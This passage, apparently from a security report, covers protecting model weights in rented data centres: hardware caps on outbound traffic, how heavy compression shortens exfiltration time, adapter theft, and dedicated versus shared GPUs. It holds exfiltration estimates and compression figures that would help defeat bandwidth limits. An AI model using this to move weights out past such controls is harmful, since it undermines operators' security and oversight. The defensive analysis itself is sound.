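| 0.34 GB adapter | 3 seconds | 4.5 minutes | 45 minutes |

The limit on outgoing data should be in network hardware that software on the servers cannot change, so that it works even if an intruder controls every server. The hardware can count encrypted traffic without reading it. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) gives the basic argument that if only 10 GB leaves a data centre, nobody can steal more than 10 GB over the network. A speed limit only delays theft, so the operator also needs a cap on total volume or an alarm when traffic stays unusually high.

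The limit has to leave room for customers' answers. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) assumes that an average user receives ten pages of text a day, or 240,000 bits. At that rate, 100,000 users need an average of only 0.28 Mbit/s, so a limit of 1 Mbit/s leaves some room for busy periods. But 100 million users need 278 Mbit/s, and at that speed an attacker could copy out a 140 GB model in 67 minutes. Images raise the required limit further, because one image a day adds 50 times as much data as the text.

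An output limit works best for a very large model with few users, which may help explain why RAND's specialists disagreed so strongly about such limits. Some considered them extremely useful and cheap, while others thought they would fail and severely disrupt legitimate use. The draft by Thiergart and colleagues likewise assumes that the model is much larger than its normal output, and requires other controls if it is not.

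#### Compression on both sides

Compression shortens every time in the table. A thief can compress a model more heavily than usual because the stolen copy doesn't have to run efficiently, and more training can repair the damage later. Brown and colleagues compressed a 1.5-billion-parameter model by a factor of about 14. After retraining, it scored 54.9% on a general knowledge test, compared with 56.5% for the original.

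Compression did more damage to a model with 7 billion parameters, reducing its score from 70.5% to 65.5% when the model was compressed about five times and to 48.5% at about 11 times. This model got much less retraining, so a thief with more computing power might do better. Brown and colleagues also suggest that compression of 100 times or more may be possible for larger models, but they base this on how closely the compressed numbers match the originals and did not test whether such a model still works. An operator should plan for at least a fivefold reduction and treat a 14-fold reduction as plausible.

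Operators can set a tighter limit on outgoing data if they compress answers before the limit applies and restore them on the other side. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* reports that a language model shrank chat text to 9% of its size with an adapter for the right topic, and to 18% without the adapter. The tighter limit could make up for much of what a thief gains by compressing the weights.

The idea in the paper's title goes further by having a powerful model inside the protected area answer ten yes-or-no questions from a weaker model outside, which then writes the full answer. This method is not yet a practical substitute for normal answers. On one very hard test, ten answers from Claude Opus let the smaller Haiku correct its answers to 7.9% of the problems that only Opus had solved, compared with 6.5% when Haiku answered its own questions.

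These measures do little to protect an adapter from theft. A 0.34 GB file is about as large as one day's text for 11,000 users, so a limit on outgoing data low enough to prevent its theft would also block the normal traffic of a fairly small service. Tenants with adapters have to rely on access controls, separate keys and alerts.

### Three deployments, three sets of measures

A company that serves open-weight models has no reason to hide the weights, since anyone can download them. It should still check their hashes against the publisher's, because an altered model could give tenants harmful answers. It mainly needs to protect prompts, logs and tenants' credentials. A sensible minimum is RAND's level 2 plus salted caches, short log retention and limits on what staff can read. Confidential computing is worth offering to tenants with medical or legal data, but other tenants may not want to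 pay for it.

A platform that hosts private fine-tuned models should aim for level 3, since criminals and insiders are the most likely thieves. It needs separate keys and server identities for each tenant, and alerts on unexpected key use. Tenants who can run code should get their own virtual machines and whole GPUs. For tenants who only send prompts, the platform can reasonably put many adapters on one GPU, provided it tells them that one break-in could expose all the adapters. Limits on outbound traffic still help protect complete models and large datasets.

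A developer that serves a frontier model from rented data centres has to consider attacks by states as well, which points to level 4. The KMS should release keys only to attested software on a list of known machines, and no single administrator should be able to change that policy. The developer also needs dedicated servers in locked cages, a limit on outbound data that matches its real traffic, and account checks against distillation. Even with these measures, the developer depends on the data centre's staff, and RAND warns that defending weights is much harder in a country whose own intelligence services might want them. A developer that can't accept that risk should keep its most dangerous models out of rented data centres.

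### Dedicated or shared hardware?

The best argument for dedicated hardware is that it protects against flaws nobody has found yet. Rowhammer attacks on GPUs, for example, became far more powerful in about a year. A tenant that didn't share its machines had no need to follow that research or trust the operator to react to it. Dedicated hardware is also easier to monitor, because all activity on it should come from one customer's workload.

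One argument for sharing GPUs is that dedicated ones would not have stopped the attackers at Fireworks, who used stolen credentials and a supplier's systems. None of the published GPU attacks took weights from another tenant with its own virtual machine and a whole data-centre GPU. Sharing also saves a lot of money, some of which an operator could spend on better credentials, logging and patching.

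The two options differ mainly in the cost of idle GPUs and the risk from other tenants. They offer about the same protection against dishonest administrators, physical attacks and distillation.

Suppose a dedicated server costs $210,000 a year, and a tenant sharing it would pay a fifth of that. Dedicated hardware then costs the tenant an extra $168,000 a year. If theft of the model would cost its owner $100 million, the extra expense is worthwhile if it reduces the yearly chance of theft by at least 0.17 percentage points. For a fine-tuned model worth $1 million, the reduction would have to be about 17 points. A reduction that large is implausible because a thief with stolen credentials could take the model from either kind of server.
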